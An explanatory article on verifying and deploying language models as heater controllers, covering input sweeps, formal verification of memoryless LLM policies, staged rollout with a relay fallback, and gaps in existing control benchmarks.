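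A model can be 99.9% accurate in the sweep and still make the heater switch twice as often as it should. Suppose its only wrong answer is "off" at 20.0 °C with the heater on. If the software reads the temperature every ten seconds, the example room can't pass 20.0 °C without the model receiving that value. The heater therefore always stops halfway through the deadband and switches 30 times an hour instead of 15.

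The sweep only works if the answers are repeatable, so the engineer should run it at least twice. If the answers vary, running each case ten times takes about ten hours and gives a rough error rate for each one. Adding a second thermometer with 400 possible values raises the number of cases to 320,000, which would take 16 days of calls. With that many cases, the engineer can test all the values near the thresholds and a random sample of the rest.

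A list of a model's wrong answers doesn't show how they affect the room. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a program that queries the model for an action in every situation it can reach, combines the answers with a mathematical description of the model's surroundings, and calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt and use no memory beyond that prompt. A model acting as a thermostat meets the second condition if its prompt includes the last command.

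Researchers tested small open models on simple games. In one, the player must cross slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Four of the five models fell in with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a program trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it could reach only four squares, none of them the goal. The results are consistent with a model that always answered "up" and slid along the top edge. A heater that never turns on would also pass an overheating test, so the engineer has to check that the temperature doesn't fall too low as well.

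The sweep's 800 answers form a table that can run the heater without the model. Software can use it to simulate years of operation in seconds, for any delay or heater power. If the table passes these simulations, there is little reason to keep calling the model for such a simple rule.

### From simulation to limited control

CISA and its partners recommend starting with quick, simple tests on separate equipment, then moving to more realistic ones. These include hardware in the loop, in which real control hardware runs against a simulated plant. Only after enough of this testing should the system go into live operation. For a heater, the stages could look like this:

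| Stage | What controls the heater | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the model, while the simulated room keeps running | it passes the sweep and every change above |
| Real heater, model advising | the coded relay | two weeks without a wrong or late answer |
| Limited authority | the model, at reduced power and with someone nearby | a month with no more switching than the relay |
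| Normal use | the model, with the relay as fallback | back to advising after any change to model, prompt or plant |

In the advising stage, the model receives real readings and the software records its answers without using them. This reveals slow answers, lost calls and odd readings at no risk to the equipment. It can't reveal oscillation the model would cause, because the relay's commands still determine the temperature. This stage also makes the model's errors look less serious. If the model wrongly answers "off" inside the deadband, the next prompt still lists the relay's "on" as the last command. If the model were in control, that prompt would list "off", and the hold rule would preserve the mistake.

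A model with limited authority therefore needs an automatic fallback. In the example room with a one-minute delay, the relay switches 10 times an hour and keeps the temperature between 18.5 and 21.5 °C. The software could return control to the relay after 15 switches in an hour or a reading outside 18 to 22 °C, and leave it there until a person has checked the log. CISA also advises recording the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from actions by people and other software.

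With an adjustable actuator, the similarity between successive measurements can also warn of wear or damage. Van Beers and colleagues used this sign on drones, but it is too weak to use alone for small faults. With 10% of a propeller blade missing, a similarity value from a damaged drone exceeded one from a healthy drone only 59% of the time.

Even the Yokohama office trial didn't reach limited authority, because a person checked and entered every setting.

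### What existing benchmarks score

Du and Chan found no standard benchmark for language models in control loops. None of the partial benchmarks they reviewed measures whether a loop stays stable despite the model's errors. Nosrati and colleagues add that researchers often judge results by inspecting them manually and rarely test safety-critical or uncertain plants.

Some benchmarks do measure movement or stability, but they test controllers that a language model designs in advance. Shu and colleagues penalise pump movement, and Zhou and colleagues deduct points if the output is still oscillating at the end of a run. Wei and colleagues include a simulated line of 20 vehicles and check whether a change in the first vehicle's speed grows as it passes down the line. They describe this as an empirical test, not a proof of stability.

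Benchmarks that keep the model in the loop mostly score whether it completes a task. Wen and colleagues count the steps an agent takes to cross a road, the apples it eats and the orders it completes in a kitchen. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can plan and carry out the stacking of blocks at five levels of difficulty. This task has no threshold around which an actuator could chatter. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), the model sets motion targets for a simulated robot and other software turns them into robot commands, so smooth movement may be due more to that software than to the model.

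None of these benchmarks both gives a model direct control of a heater that keeps running during inference and counts how often the heater switches on or off. A simulated room could do this with existing parts, using the real-time clock from Wen and colleagues, the movement penalty from Shu and colleagues and, as the baseline, a coded relay with the same delay as the model.
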